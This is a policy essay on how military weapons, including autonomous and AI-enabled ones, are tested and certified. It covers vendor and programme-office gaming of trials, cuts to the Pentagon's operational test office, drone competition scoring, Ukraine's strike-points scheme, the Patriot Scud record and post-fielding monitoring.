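A programme office that wants a clean report can often get one without hiding anything, most simply by limiting what the red team may try. For example, it might let the team alter the target's appearance but not interfere with satellite navigation, citing the danger to nearby aircraft. Even if that danger is real, the test then shows nothing about resistance to jamming. The certificate should list jamming as untested, and the office should look for another way to test it, perhaps in a shielded chamber.

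A red team's time and access are easy to cut because they cost money. A team given two weeks with a sealed munition may spend most of that time learning what an enemy could find out from a captured one. Contractors often have legitimate reasons to keep their software secret, but testers can protect it with confidentiality agreements or by having the team work at the contractor's site.

An office can also change the rules once the red team starts winning, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge did. Safety sometimes requires a rule change, so an absolute ban would be unwise. Testers can instead record the result up to that point, explain the change and treat the rest as a separate test.

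If reporting rules count a finding only when the team demonstrates it from start to finish, the report may omit a serious weakness because the team ran out of range time. A contractor may also close a finding by blocking only the exact pattern the team used, which repeats the mistake of defending against a fixed list. The team should attack the repaired version again with new patterns. Secrecy can also delay outside scrutiny for years. The Pentagon took eleven years to release part of Van Riper's report after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024).

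The number of findings is also a proxy metric that red teams can game. A team paid for each finding could report one weakness as five, or spend its time on trivial faults that are quick to demonstrate. It would be better to judge the team partly on how many planted faults it finds, and to ask it to describe the most damaging attack it could carry out, the resources an enemy would need for that attack, and the promising ideas it did not have time to try.

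## Who checks the evidence, and how independent are they?

A programme office can cut a red team's time or change its rules halfway only if nobody with authority and good information objects. In the American system, four organisations handle most of the evidence about a new weapon: the vendor, the programme office that manages the purchase, the test agency of the military service that will use the weapon, and the operational test office. All of them would prefer a weapon that works, but a failed test harms some of them much more than others.

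| Organisation | What it could lose if the weapon fails a test | How it could tilt the result | Why it might still want an honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Payment and later orders | Train on test material, submit the luckiest version, withhold technical details | A failure in combat could end its sales |
| Programme office | Money, time and perhaps the whole programme | Write lenient requirements, schedule easy trials | Faults cost less to fix if engineers find them early |
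| Service test agency | Goodwill of the leaders who asked for the weapon | Exclude awkward trials, compare the weapon with a poor predecessor | Troops from its own service will use the weapon |
| Operational test office | Little directly, but the Secretary of Defense controls its staff and budget | Approve a weak test plan, soften a report | Its reputation depends on finding faults |

### What each party gains from a pass

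The vendor knows the most about the weapon and has the most to gain from a good score. Buyers can demand information in the contract, but they need to know what to ask for. A GAO review of 13 AI purchases found that key agencies, including the Department of Defense, were not systematically collecting lessons from them, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. An agency may therefore start almost from the beginning when it negotiates with a vendor that has learned from selling to several others.

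A programme manager benefits from finding faults early in development, when there is time to fix them, but a fault found just before a production decision could delay or end the programme. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, says in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that poor operational test results anger a weapon's supporters by interrupting the flow of money. The same programme staff could therefore be candid in developmental testing and defensive in operational testing.

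Service testers work for the same leaders who want the weapon, as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out in the same article. Grazier adds that senior officers hope for industry jobs when they retire. He gives no figures for how often that hope affects a test, but the chain of command is reason enough for concern. It doesn't always decide a test's outcome, though, since the Army's own experimentation centre judged the Sergeant York ineffective when other Army evaluators were more favourable.

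The operational test office has no weapon to sell and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, but it cannot stop a programme when it finds problems, as a CNN report carried by KTVZ noted. Full production of a major weapon has to wait for the office's report, but it can go ahead even if the report is negative.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how strict the office is. In fiscal 2024 it approved all but one of the test master plans it evaluated, according to its *2024 Executive Summary*, and rejected that one because the programme lacked the resources to carry it out. The high approval rate could mean that the office is lenient, or that it is strict and had weak plans corrected before they came up for approval. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) alleged that the office left out analysis because it knew what the services did not want it to address. That is difficult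 to check because outsiders can't examine analysis that was never written.

The office may also be too slow to approve a good weapon. People will blame it if it misses a fault, but they are much less likely to blame it for casualties among troops who spent another year without the weapon. Its independence protects against pressure to pass a bad weapon but does not ensure that it gives enough weight to the harm caused by delay.

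More reviewers help only if they have separate information. Suppose a weapon has a serious flaw and each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If they examine independent evidence, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. If they all read the same test report, and the flaw is visible either to all of them or to none, the chance is still 50%. Engineers, lawyers and senior officials could all approve a weapon while relying on the same score from the vendor.

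### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times reported. The number had risen to 45 by September. The Pentagon said it aimed to remove redundancy and save $300 million a year. Supporters of the cuts argue that the services do most of the testing anyway and that the office can still step in on selected programmes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

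GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the results. The office's oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, later 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

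The last row is only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. The shorter list only partly reflects reduced scrutiny, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a non-profit watchdog, gives different counts, 251 and 152. The office issues its lists at irregular intervals, so the counts may come from different dates.

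Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to the central database of test results for about two months, because the order interrupted the contract under which the Institute for Defense Analyses managed it. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, and more junior officials may find it harder to tell a general that a test is inadequate.

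Autonomous weapons may be particularly exposed to these changes. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though it created new units for cyber and space. Many new weapons also come through the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of this route, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using it. The route lies outside the office's formal mandate, and action officers told GAO that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The Pentagon's directive still requires tests of an autonomous weapon bought this way, but if the weapon is not on the list, the service buying it can test it without the office's approval of the test plan.

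GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons with undocumented shortfalls reaching troops, but it did not identify a fielded weapon with one. Much of its evidence about the effects came from action officers, who had lost colleagues and taken on more work, so they had reason to emphasise the harm. But the staffing figures and the two months without data do not depend on their opinions.

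The lack of a confirmed failure is only slightly reassuring. GAO finished its work 13 months after the order, and many weapons take years to reach troops. And a shortfall that no tester has recorded might come to light only when the weapon fails in use.

### Test reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026 the operational test office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel, government employees and some contractors, to access them. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

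The concern is reasonable, because software can now search thousands of pages for a weakness that no single report describes, and a list of conditions in which a munition failed would be useful to an enemy. But the measure did little to protect the old reports. POGO found on 17 August that many files were still on the same website for anyone who had their addresses, and it republished them. Foreign intelligence services had also had up to 25 years to copy the reports. The argument is much stronger for future reports, but the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether those would be public.

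POGO says the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that can be distributed without restriction. The other requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

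Earlier administrations restricted the reports too. The public edition of January 2022 withheld information on 22 programmes, according to Breaking Defense (2022). It left out all the performance results for the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter whose gearbox and rotor problems had appeared in earlier editions. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind an earlier decision to keep a report off the website was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie favoured publication and said the office could put sensitive details in a classified version.

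Public reports make gaming riskier because outsiders can compare one year with the next. An analyst might notice that a programme reported hits against manoeuvring targets last year and only "objectives met" this year. Congress can still compare the restricted reports, but its members have little time and get much of their information from journalists and watchdog groups. Those groups and journalists have now lost easy access, while some contractor staff have the cards needed to read the reports.

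### Ten AI projects and a small oversight staff

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also checks military AI through its Responsible AI Division, which helps projects apply the Pentagon's principles. GAO's survey of ten projects, published on 14 October 2026, found weaknesses there too. Four officials had project requirements that did not match those principles, and six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project operationally, KJZZ reported.

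That second figure is not necessarily bad news, because looking for risks is part of a team's job. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But GAO asked officials about their own projects, so the problems they admitted are more convincing than their reassurances. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the principles came in a memo, not a formal department instruction.

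The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing needs and write a charter, but it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

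### The case for speed

Delaying a weapon can also kill people. If drones attack a base every week, soldiers may die while testers wait for the right weather or lawyers wait for a signature, and those deaths will not appear in any test report. Hegseth made this argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops lose a fight or their lives. On this view, a force should accept some bad purchases if it gets good weapons sooner.

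The counter-drone memo of September 2026 applies this idea by allowing interim approvals and the reuse of other agencies' test results. To see when that would be wise, suppose a new counter-drone weapon has a 70% chance of being sound and saving ten lives a month. It has a 30% chance of a hidden fault that makes it useless against drones and causes four deaths a month, perhaps by hitting friendly aircraft. A test takes three months and always reveals the fault, and the threat will last two years.

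| Policy | Expected net lives saved |
|---|---|
| Field the weapon at once and never test it | 139 |
| Test it first and field it only if it is sound | 147 |
| Field it at once, test it meanwhile and withdraw it if faulty | 164 |

Interim approval is the best policy here because it saves 17 more lives than waiting. However, this advantage depends on testers finishing the test and the force withdrawing the weapon if it is faulty. If the chance that both happen is below about 31%, waiting is better. A unit that has trained on the weapon and has no replacement may be reluctant to give it up, and an understaffed test office may never finish the test.

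The initial estimate also has to be accurate. If a vendor has gamed the score behind it and the weapon really has only a 20% chance of being sound, early fielding loses an average of 1.2 lives a month until the test is complete. An interim approval relies on the tests done so far, so a gamed test could cause harm before anyone runs a better one.

The memo has some safeguards. It does not authorise compromises to public or troop safety, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov reported that the memo also treats delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. This is a much better measure than the number of systems delivered.

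The choice of coordinator for the reviews is more worrying. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth created in 2025 to lead the Pentagon's work against small drones, now also coordinates weapons safety reviews. Its staff will know the threat well, which should help them recognise pointless delays. But an official who refuses a weapon has to explain the decision to an organisation that exists to get such weapons into use.

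### What the critics dispute

Critics of the cuts mostly accept that delay is harmful but deny that independent testing causes much of it. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments found no undue delays or expense from the operational test office's work. When a test finds a fault, the repair may take months, but the fault would exist without the test. This argument is less persuasive for counter-drone weapons, because much of the delay the Pentagon wants to remove comes from approvals and radio-frequency permissions that follow or accompany testing.

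GAO has argued that better testing can speed up programmes. In December 2025 it compared Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the Pentagon had carried out none of them.

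The critics also argue that independence matters most when a programme is rushed, because officials are then most tempted to waive a trial. This seems right. In the counter-drone example, the best policy is to field the weapon quickly and have somebody outside the programme keep testing it. Hegseth's order sped up approval in some areas but also left fewer people to do that testing.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

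GAO made no formal recommendations in June but raised several options for Congress. One is to require the operational test office to oversee middle-tier programmes in some form. This would close an obvious gap, but the office would need more staff. If it added the other 95 or so programmes to its list without hiring, it would have about six programmes for each of its 45 civilian posts.

The office's funding is harder to protect than its mandate. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the Pentagon still proposed its two-thirds cut for fiscal 2027. The act leaves the Secretary to decide how much is enough, so a fixed minimum would probably protect the office better. Congress also ordered a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing a 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted it by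 May.

Another of GAO's options, a government-owned store of digital test data, may do the most to prevent gaming. Testers with their own copy of the raw results could look for discarded trials, repeated attempts and changes in the target without help from the programme office. They would still need rules requiring programmes to deposit every trial, because a store of only successful trials would make the problem worse.

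*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes two changes earlier in the process. The Pentagon would identify AI systems by their technical characteristics instead of relying on vendors or programme offices to report them. Contracts would require vendors to disclose how they built a system and which parts use AI, so that testers do not miss a "hidden AI" component. Both changes would take the decision about whether to disclose AI away from people who might benefit from a less demanding test.

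CNAS also wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors the same validated simulators. This would save money and make results comparable, but contractors could then train their systems to suit the test simulator, including its faults. The Pentagon could share most of the simulator and reserve some terrain, enemy behaviour and sensor models for the official test. CNAS also advises programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. This can improve a poor metric but can also let a failing weapon pass, so testers should settle the metrics before each official test and report results on the old ones too.

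A more basic objection is about who decides what counts as a good score. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with "manufactured metrics". They mainly object to using general benchmarks to support military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators have no general test for vehicles and instead approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use. They argue that a model's score on puzzles cannot show that it is fit to acquire targets.

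Khlaaf and West add that developers with an interest in selling their models have been setting the acceptable level of risk, with little independent scrutiny. Corporate secrecy hides how a model works, and military secrecy hides how a force uses it. They want elected representatives and regulators to set the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation, as they did for nuclear power. Engineers would then measure whether a system meets it.

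They illustrate such limits with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to state how rarely a protective system may fail when needed. The least demanding level allows failure up to 10% of the time, and 29 trials could support that at 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule. The most demanding level allows failure at most 0.01% of the time, which would take about 30,000 trials. A vendor that could choose its own level would have much less need to game the test.

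Khlaaf and West are right to object to general benchmarks, but they take some of their argument too far. AI has improved greatly since they wrote, so their doubts about whether it works well enough to be useful are much less convincing now. Still, a model can excel at mathematics without there being any evidence that it can choose targets. They also reject average human performance as a standard for acceptable risk. They are right that a machine may fail in ways people do not, but a commander's alternative is often a tired operator or no defence at all. Officials need to compare a weapon with that alternative to decide whether fielding it would reduce harm, and they also need a limit on risk that the weapon must meet whatever the comparison shows.

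Independent testers also need to know what happens after a weapon enters service. The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July would create a programme for reporting and investigating AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover problems in development, testing, purchasing and operations, so testers could check whether a fault in the field had already appeared in a trial that somebody left out. Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final bill after Thanksgiving, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

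## Can results from competitions and combat replace certification tests?

While Congress negotiates over testing rules, the Pentagon is turning to results from competitions and combat as evidence. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to put the military's scattered drone programmes under a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", MeriTalk reported.

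There is a good argument for using results from competitions and combat. The Sergeant York met 87% of its specifications and still could not protect the troops it was built for, and soldiers who fly a drone against a jammer may learn things that no specification covers. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the project would replace the tests in Directive 3000.09. But if a ranking decides who gets an order for thousands of drones, officials may find it hard to refuse to certify those drones afterwards.

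Little is known about how the project will test systems. The October letter gives no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for issuing guidance to the force, talking with Congress and choosing a commander, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. None of the reported deadlines concerns testing. Hegseth wants to try systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony*, from the Polish site Portal Obronny.

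The National Law Review expects one task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. People who want to deploy a weapon quickly would then also be responsible for finding reasons not to deploy it. A Senate proposal for a similar command would also give it operational test authority.

### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon already runs a competition of the kind West and Strasiser describe. Drone Dominance is a $1.1 billion programme to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones in four phases, each built around a fly-off called a Gauntlet. Most of these drones are probably not autonomous weapons under the directive, because an operator picks the target. Neros, one of the winners, says its drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). But the programme favours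 more autonomy in later phases, so its scoring matters for autonomous weapons too.

| | Gauntlet I (February–March 2026) | Gauntlet II (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | About 25 companies | 23 drone models from 19 companies |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training | Two hours | About three days planned |
| Did companies know the missions? | The likely ones | Not in full |
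| Deliberate jamming | No | Yes |
| Drones the Pentagon planned to buy | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

In the first round, troops attacked a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away and then targets in an urban area. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the score, out of 100, combined results from the two missions, the operators' ratings and an estimate of how many drones each company could produce. Companies knew roughly what to expect because an earlier notice, whose details DefenseScoop published, described a likely 10-kilometre strike over open ground and a one-kilometre urban strike, both with a two-kilogram dummy payload. The winner, Skycutter, scored 99.3. "We just aced every mission profile they gave us," its operations director said in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

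Officials wrote that the leaderboard was only a snapshot of how the invited companies did in those missions, not a statement about the best drones in the industry, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Travis Metz, who led the programme, acknowledged that weather and differences between operators added noise, Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

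Eight hundred flights among 25 companies is 32 each. If the score were the percentage of successful flights, and a drone's true success rate were 70%, its score would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. The last four companies to win orders scored between 70.0 and 70.3. The real score has other components, so this is only a rough guide, but a gap of 0.3 points is too small to show which drone is better.

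The second round had about 81 flights for each model, which cuts the standard deviation to about 5 points, but more money was at stake. The official rules, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), projected orders of 8,000 drones for first place in each of the two mission areas, 4,000 for fifth place, and none for sixth. At $4,500 for each long-range drone, the difference between fifth and sixth was $18 million, excluding warheads.

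The rankings changed a good deal between rounds. Skycutter fell to fourth in long-range strike and missed the top five in close-quarters fighting, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Swarm Defense, XTEND and Vector, which had won no orders in the first round, each made a top five. Some companies had probably improved, and the missions were harder. A high rank in March was a poor guide to rank in August, even though both rounds took place on the same continent with no enemy trying to kill the operators.

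Officials also announced that all 11 long-range models reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round. That probably reflects real progress, but the two figures may count different things. The 24% may refer to individual aircraft, while a model may have qualified if any one of its aircraft arrived. In that case, a model whose aircraft each had a 24% chance of arriving would still qualify 94% of the time if it had ten attempts. A qualifying event in June had also removed the weakest entrants.

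### What a company could optimise

The second round's rules included several sensible protections. Troops flew the drones, companies did not know every scenario, and the Pentagon kept its scoring formula secret. Each company also had to deliver 120 drones two weeks beforehand, which tested whether it could make them and left little time for adjustments.

A company could still raise its score in ways that would matter much less in war, most obviously through its choice of radio frequencies. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that test ranges face tight limits on the signals they may transmit, which restricts realistic jamming. A company that learned which frequencies the range could not jam could build its drone's control link around them. The drone would then score well in the trial, but an enemy not bound by those limits could jam it in war.

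A company could also design for beginners. Ease of use matters to an army that must train thousands of people quickly, but a drone that is slightly easier to use on the third day may be worse for someone who has flown it for six months. Metz said operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measurement. The answers may be an excellent summary, or operators who had just watched a drone hit its target may have rated everything about it highly, in which case their opinion adds little to the strike result.

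The 120 drones may not resemble the next 8,000, because a company can inspect each of the first 120 by hand and use its best motors. Officials could counter this by drawing test drones at random from a much larger batch. Production scores have problems too. The Pentagon had scored companies on their ability to produce, but *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that parts shortages slowed deliveries from first-round winners.

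The published criteria stress speed, tempo, accuracy and operator workload but mention no penalty for attacking the wrong thing, which is their largest gap for certification. Scenarios do require operators to identify enemy assets correctly. But the rules also list automated target recognition as a feature likely to help a drone win, and a recogniser that fires on doubtful targets will often be faster than one that checks again. The competition therefore rewards the hastier recogniser unless the course includes objects such as ambulances and tractors and deducts a lot of points for hitting them.

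An official told companies that the programme was happy to get "the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. That approach is reasonable for batteries but bad for software that chooses targets. However, the programme does not rely on the competition alone for safety. The second-round rules required a weapons safety board to approve live warheads or grant a waiver, and the third-round documents on NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page include a separate software safety programme.

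### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine goes further by scoring units on combat itself. Since 2024, drone units have uploaded video of their strikes, and reviewers in Kyiv check it and award points. Since 2025, units have been able to spend the points on drones and other equipment in a government-run online market. According to reports in 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points, a damaged one 20 and a rocket launcher up to 50.

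The government changes the point values as its priorities change. It raised the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six, and in autumn 2025 to 12. Capturing a soldier earned about ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. If the reward for destroying a tank stayed at 40 points, it fell from the equivalent of killing 20 soldiers to just over three.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the scheme, said that infantry kills doubled within a month after the reward rose from two points to six. Units evidently respond to point values, though some of the increase may have other causes. Russia was sending more men forward on foot in small groups, and units had a new reason to film kills they would previously have left unrecorded.

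The side effects are what Campbell would have predicted. Soldiers told the BBC in July 2025 that some units disputed credit for each other's hits or attacked vehicles that were already out of action. A second strike on a disabled tank can make sense if the enemy might tow it away and repair it. Reviewers can refuse to credit a second strike, but they see only the clip that the unit submits.

The scheme is a clever way to send equipment to units that use it well, and it has given Ukraine a huge archive of combat video. It is much weaker as evidence about a weapon, because units earn points for the total number of hits, not the share of attempts that succeed. A drone that hits 20% of the time earns more points from ten flights than one that hits 50% of the time earns from three. The scheme also awards no points when a munition correctly avoids attacking a bus.

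### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

The Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War shows how hard combat results can be to interpret. Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, which were defended by American-made Patriot interceptors. Although the army was watching and millions of people saw the explosions on television, the official success rate fell with each review.

| Date | Source | Figure |
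|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | 80% success in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army, revised | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strongest evidence of a warhead kill in about 9% of engagements |
| 1993 | George Lewis and Theodore Postol | Very low, possibly zero |

Part of the fall came from the meaning of "intercept". An Army general told Congress in 1992 that Bush's figure was not wrong, because an intercept meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. A Scud could therefore count as intercepted even if its warhead still exploded in Tel Aviv.

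GAO's 9% is the approximate share of engagements with the strongest evidence of a warhead kill, such as Patriot fragments in the Scud's wreckage or radar data showing debris after the Patriot exploded. People often misquote it as a success rate. The Army had rated its own confidence in each engagement and was highly confident of a warhead kill in about a quarter of them. In the engagements without the strongest evidence, a Patriot might have destroyed the warhead, damaged it, pushed it off course or missed, and GAO concluded that the data to determine which did not exist.

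Lewis and Postol, then both at MIT, reviewed television footage of the engagements. They repeatedly saw Patriots explode and Scuds continue to the ground, and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead. Postol had also pointed out that damage per Scud in Israel rose after the Patriots arrived, although that could depend on where the missiles happened to fall.

Defenders of Patriot objected that ordinary video was too slow to judge a near miss. That is fair for the moment of interception, since a Scud falling at two kilometres a second moves nearly 70 metres between frames, but it is a weaker objection to the observation that Scuds later exploded on the ground. A panel of physicists led by Jeremiah Sullivan reviewed the dispute in 1999 and found no criticism that overturned Lewis and Postol's main conclusions. Patriot's critics had the better case, and the first official figures were clearly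 wrong, but nobody can now establish the exact number of successful interceptions.

Many Scuds broke up as they fell because the Iraqis had lengthened them to increase their range, so crews and cameras saw several objects instead of one missile. Patriot batteries could carry data recorders, which would have helped, but American commanders in Saudi Arabia chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Army investigators reached some impact sites long afterward and sometimes had to infer a success from the absence of a crater.

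### Why combat records mislead

The most basic problem is missing data. Suppose a force launches 100 loitering munitions. Video shows 30 hits and 10 misses, and the other 60 launches have no usable footage. A report that counts only the filmed launches gives a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. A unit that sends a second drone to film only the attacks it expects to succeed will raise the reported rate without misreporting any result.

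Uncertain damage assessment causes a different error. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real kills but count 20% of misses as kills, perhaps because smoke hides the target. A munition that kills its target 50% of the time gets a reported rate of 55%, which is close to the true rate. One that succeeds 10% of the time gets a reported rate of 27%. The reported rates of the worst weapons are inflated most, because those weapons have the most misses for reviewers to mistake for kills.

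Commanders also do not assign weapons to units at random. Suppose two drones are equally good, and each hits 60% of the time with an expert unit and 20% with a new one. If experts fly 80% of the first drone's missions and 20% of the second's, the first will have a success rate of 52% and the second 28%. An official who ordered more of the first drone because of these results would be mistaking a difference in the units' skill for a difference between the drones.

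A force can reduce all three problems. The munition or its launcher can log every launch automatically, so that missing results are at least visible. Investigators, who should have nothing to gain from the findings, can then take a random sample of launches, perhaps 50 out of 1,000, and work hard to find out what happened in each. They would learn more about the weapon this way than from a thousand clips chosen by the people who earn points from them.

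### Monitoring a weapon after fielding

Combat can expose faults that tests missed, but this helps only if somebody acts on the information in time. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, with a tiny rounding error that grew as long as the system stayed on. After eight hours, the system searched for an incoming Scud about 55 metres from the right place, and after 100 hours, nearly 700 metres. Designers had expected batteries to move often and restart. Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February 1991, and the Army had a correction within days. It reached Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, the day after a battery there that had been running for about 100 hours failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

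A useful incident record must contain enough detail for engineers to reconstruct an event like that one. For a loitering munition, it would include the software version, time since start-up, position, the pictures the recogniser used, the label and score it gave, the operator's commands and the outcome. Records should cover aborted attacks and near misses as well as disasters. The repository that senators have proposed would be a good place to keep them. It would also need to include the number of launches, because ten incidents in 100 launches require a different response from ten in 10,000.

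Testers can detect a gradual decline with a cumulative-sum chart, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s. Suppose tests showed that a munition succeeds in 90% of attacks, and officials want to know quickly if its success rate falls to 80%. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, while a success is slightly less likely. The logarithms of the two likelihood ratios are about 0.69 and −0.12, or roughly six to minus one. Testers therefore keep a running tally, adding six after each failure and subtracting one after each success, but never letting it go below zero. Officials investigate when the tally reaches 30.

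| Results, in order | Tally afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0 |
| 1 failure | 6 |
| 4 successes | 2 |
| 2 failures | 14 |
| 3 successes | 11 |
| 2 failures | 23 |
| 5 successes | 18 |
| 2 failures | 30 (investigate) |

If the true rate stays at 90%, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 900 attacks. If the rate drops to 80%, the chart takes about 60 attacks on average to raise an alarm. An overall average would react much more slowly. If the munition had already made 500 attacks with 90% success, the last 19 results in the table would lower its lifetime average by only one point, to 89%. The chart reacts faster because its score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of successes cannot build up and offset later failures.

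The chart does not show the cause. The enemy may have new decoys, the crews may be tired, or a software update may have gone wrong. The chart also works badly for very rare and serious events. If the limit for a munition attacking civilian vehicles is once in 10,000 launches, officials should investigate the first case rather than wait for a tally.

### Checks on board the weapon

Runtime assurance puts a simple, thoroughly tested program in charge of a complicated one. The simple program monitors a few measurements, such as position, speed and time in the air, and lets the learned controller fly while they stay within limits. If one is about to cross its limit, the simple program takes over and does something safe, such as turning back. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a similar system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The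 Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The monitor must take over early enough to keep the munition inside its permitted area. A munition that flies at 40 metres a second and needs five seconds to turn must start turning at least 200 metres before the edge. If its position estimate could be wrong by 50 metres, it must start at least 250 metres before the edge. Jamming or false satellite signals could make that error much larger, so the monitor should have another way to check the munition's position.

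This kind of protection is hard to game, because engineers can verify a short program far more completely than a neural network, and it works whatever the network has learned. But it can enforce only rules that a short program can check, such as "stay inside this box" or "stop after 40 minutes". Checking a rule like "attack only tanks" requires another recogniser, which may well make the same mistakes if the same contractor trained both on the same pictures.

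The incident record should also include each takeover. A controller that hits its limits 20 times a month may never have left its area, but it depends on the monitor to keep it there.

### When should a weapon be recertified?

Monitoring helps only if officials agree beforehand on the consequences of an alarm. The directive provides for reviews of modified weapons, and the Senate proposal includes a three-year expiry date. Field data could supply other triggers, such as an alarm on the chart, an attack on a protected object, a rise in monitor takeovers, or the capture of a munition by the enemy, who could then study it.

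A trigger can restrict the weapon's use without grounding it. A force in the middle of a battle would probably ignore a rule that took away all its munitions after one bad week. The trigger could instead require an operator to approve each target, or withdraw approval for use at dusk but not in daylight, while engineers investigate. The commander who wants the munitions back should not decide when to lift the restriction, for the same reason that a contractor should not grade its own test.

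### What field data and tests can each show

Some facts about a weapon can be learned only in combat. Tests cannot reproduce a war's real mix of targets, an enemy who has had months to study the weapon, or crews who have not slept for two days. A force that launches 10,000 munitions will also see faults that happen once in a thousand launches, too rare for any affordable live test to reveal reliably.

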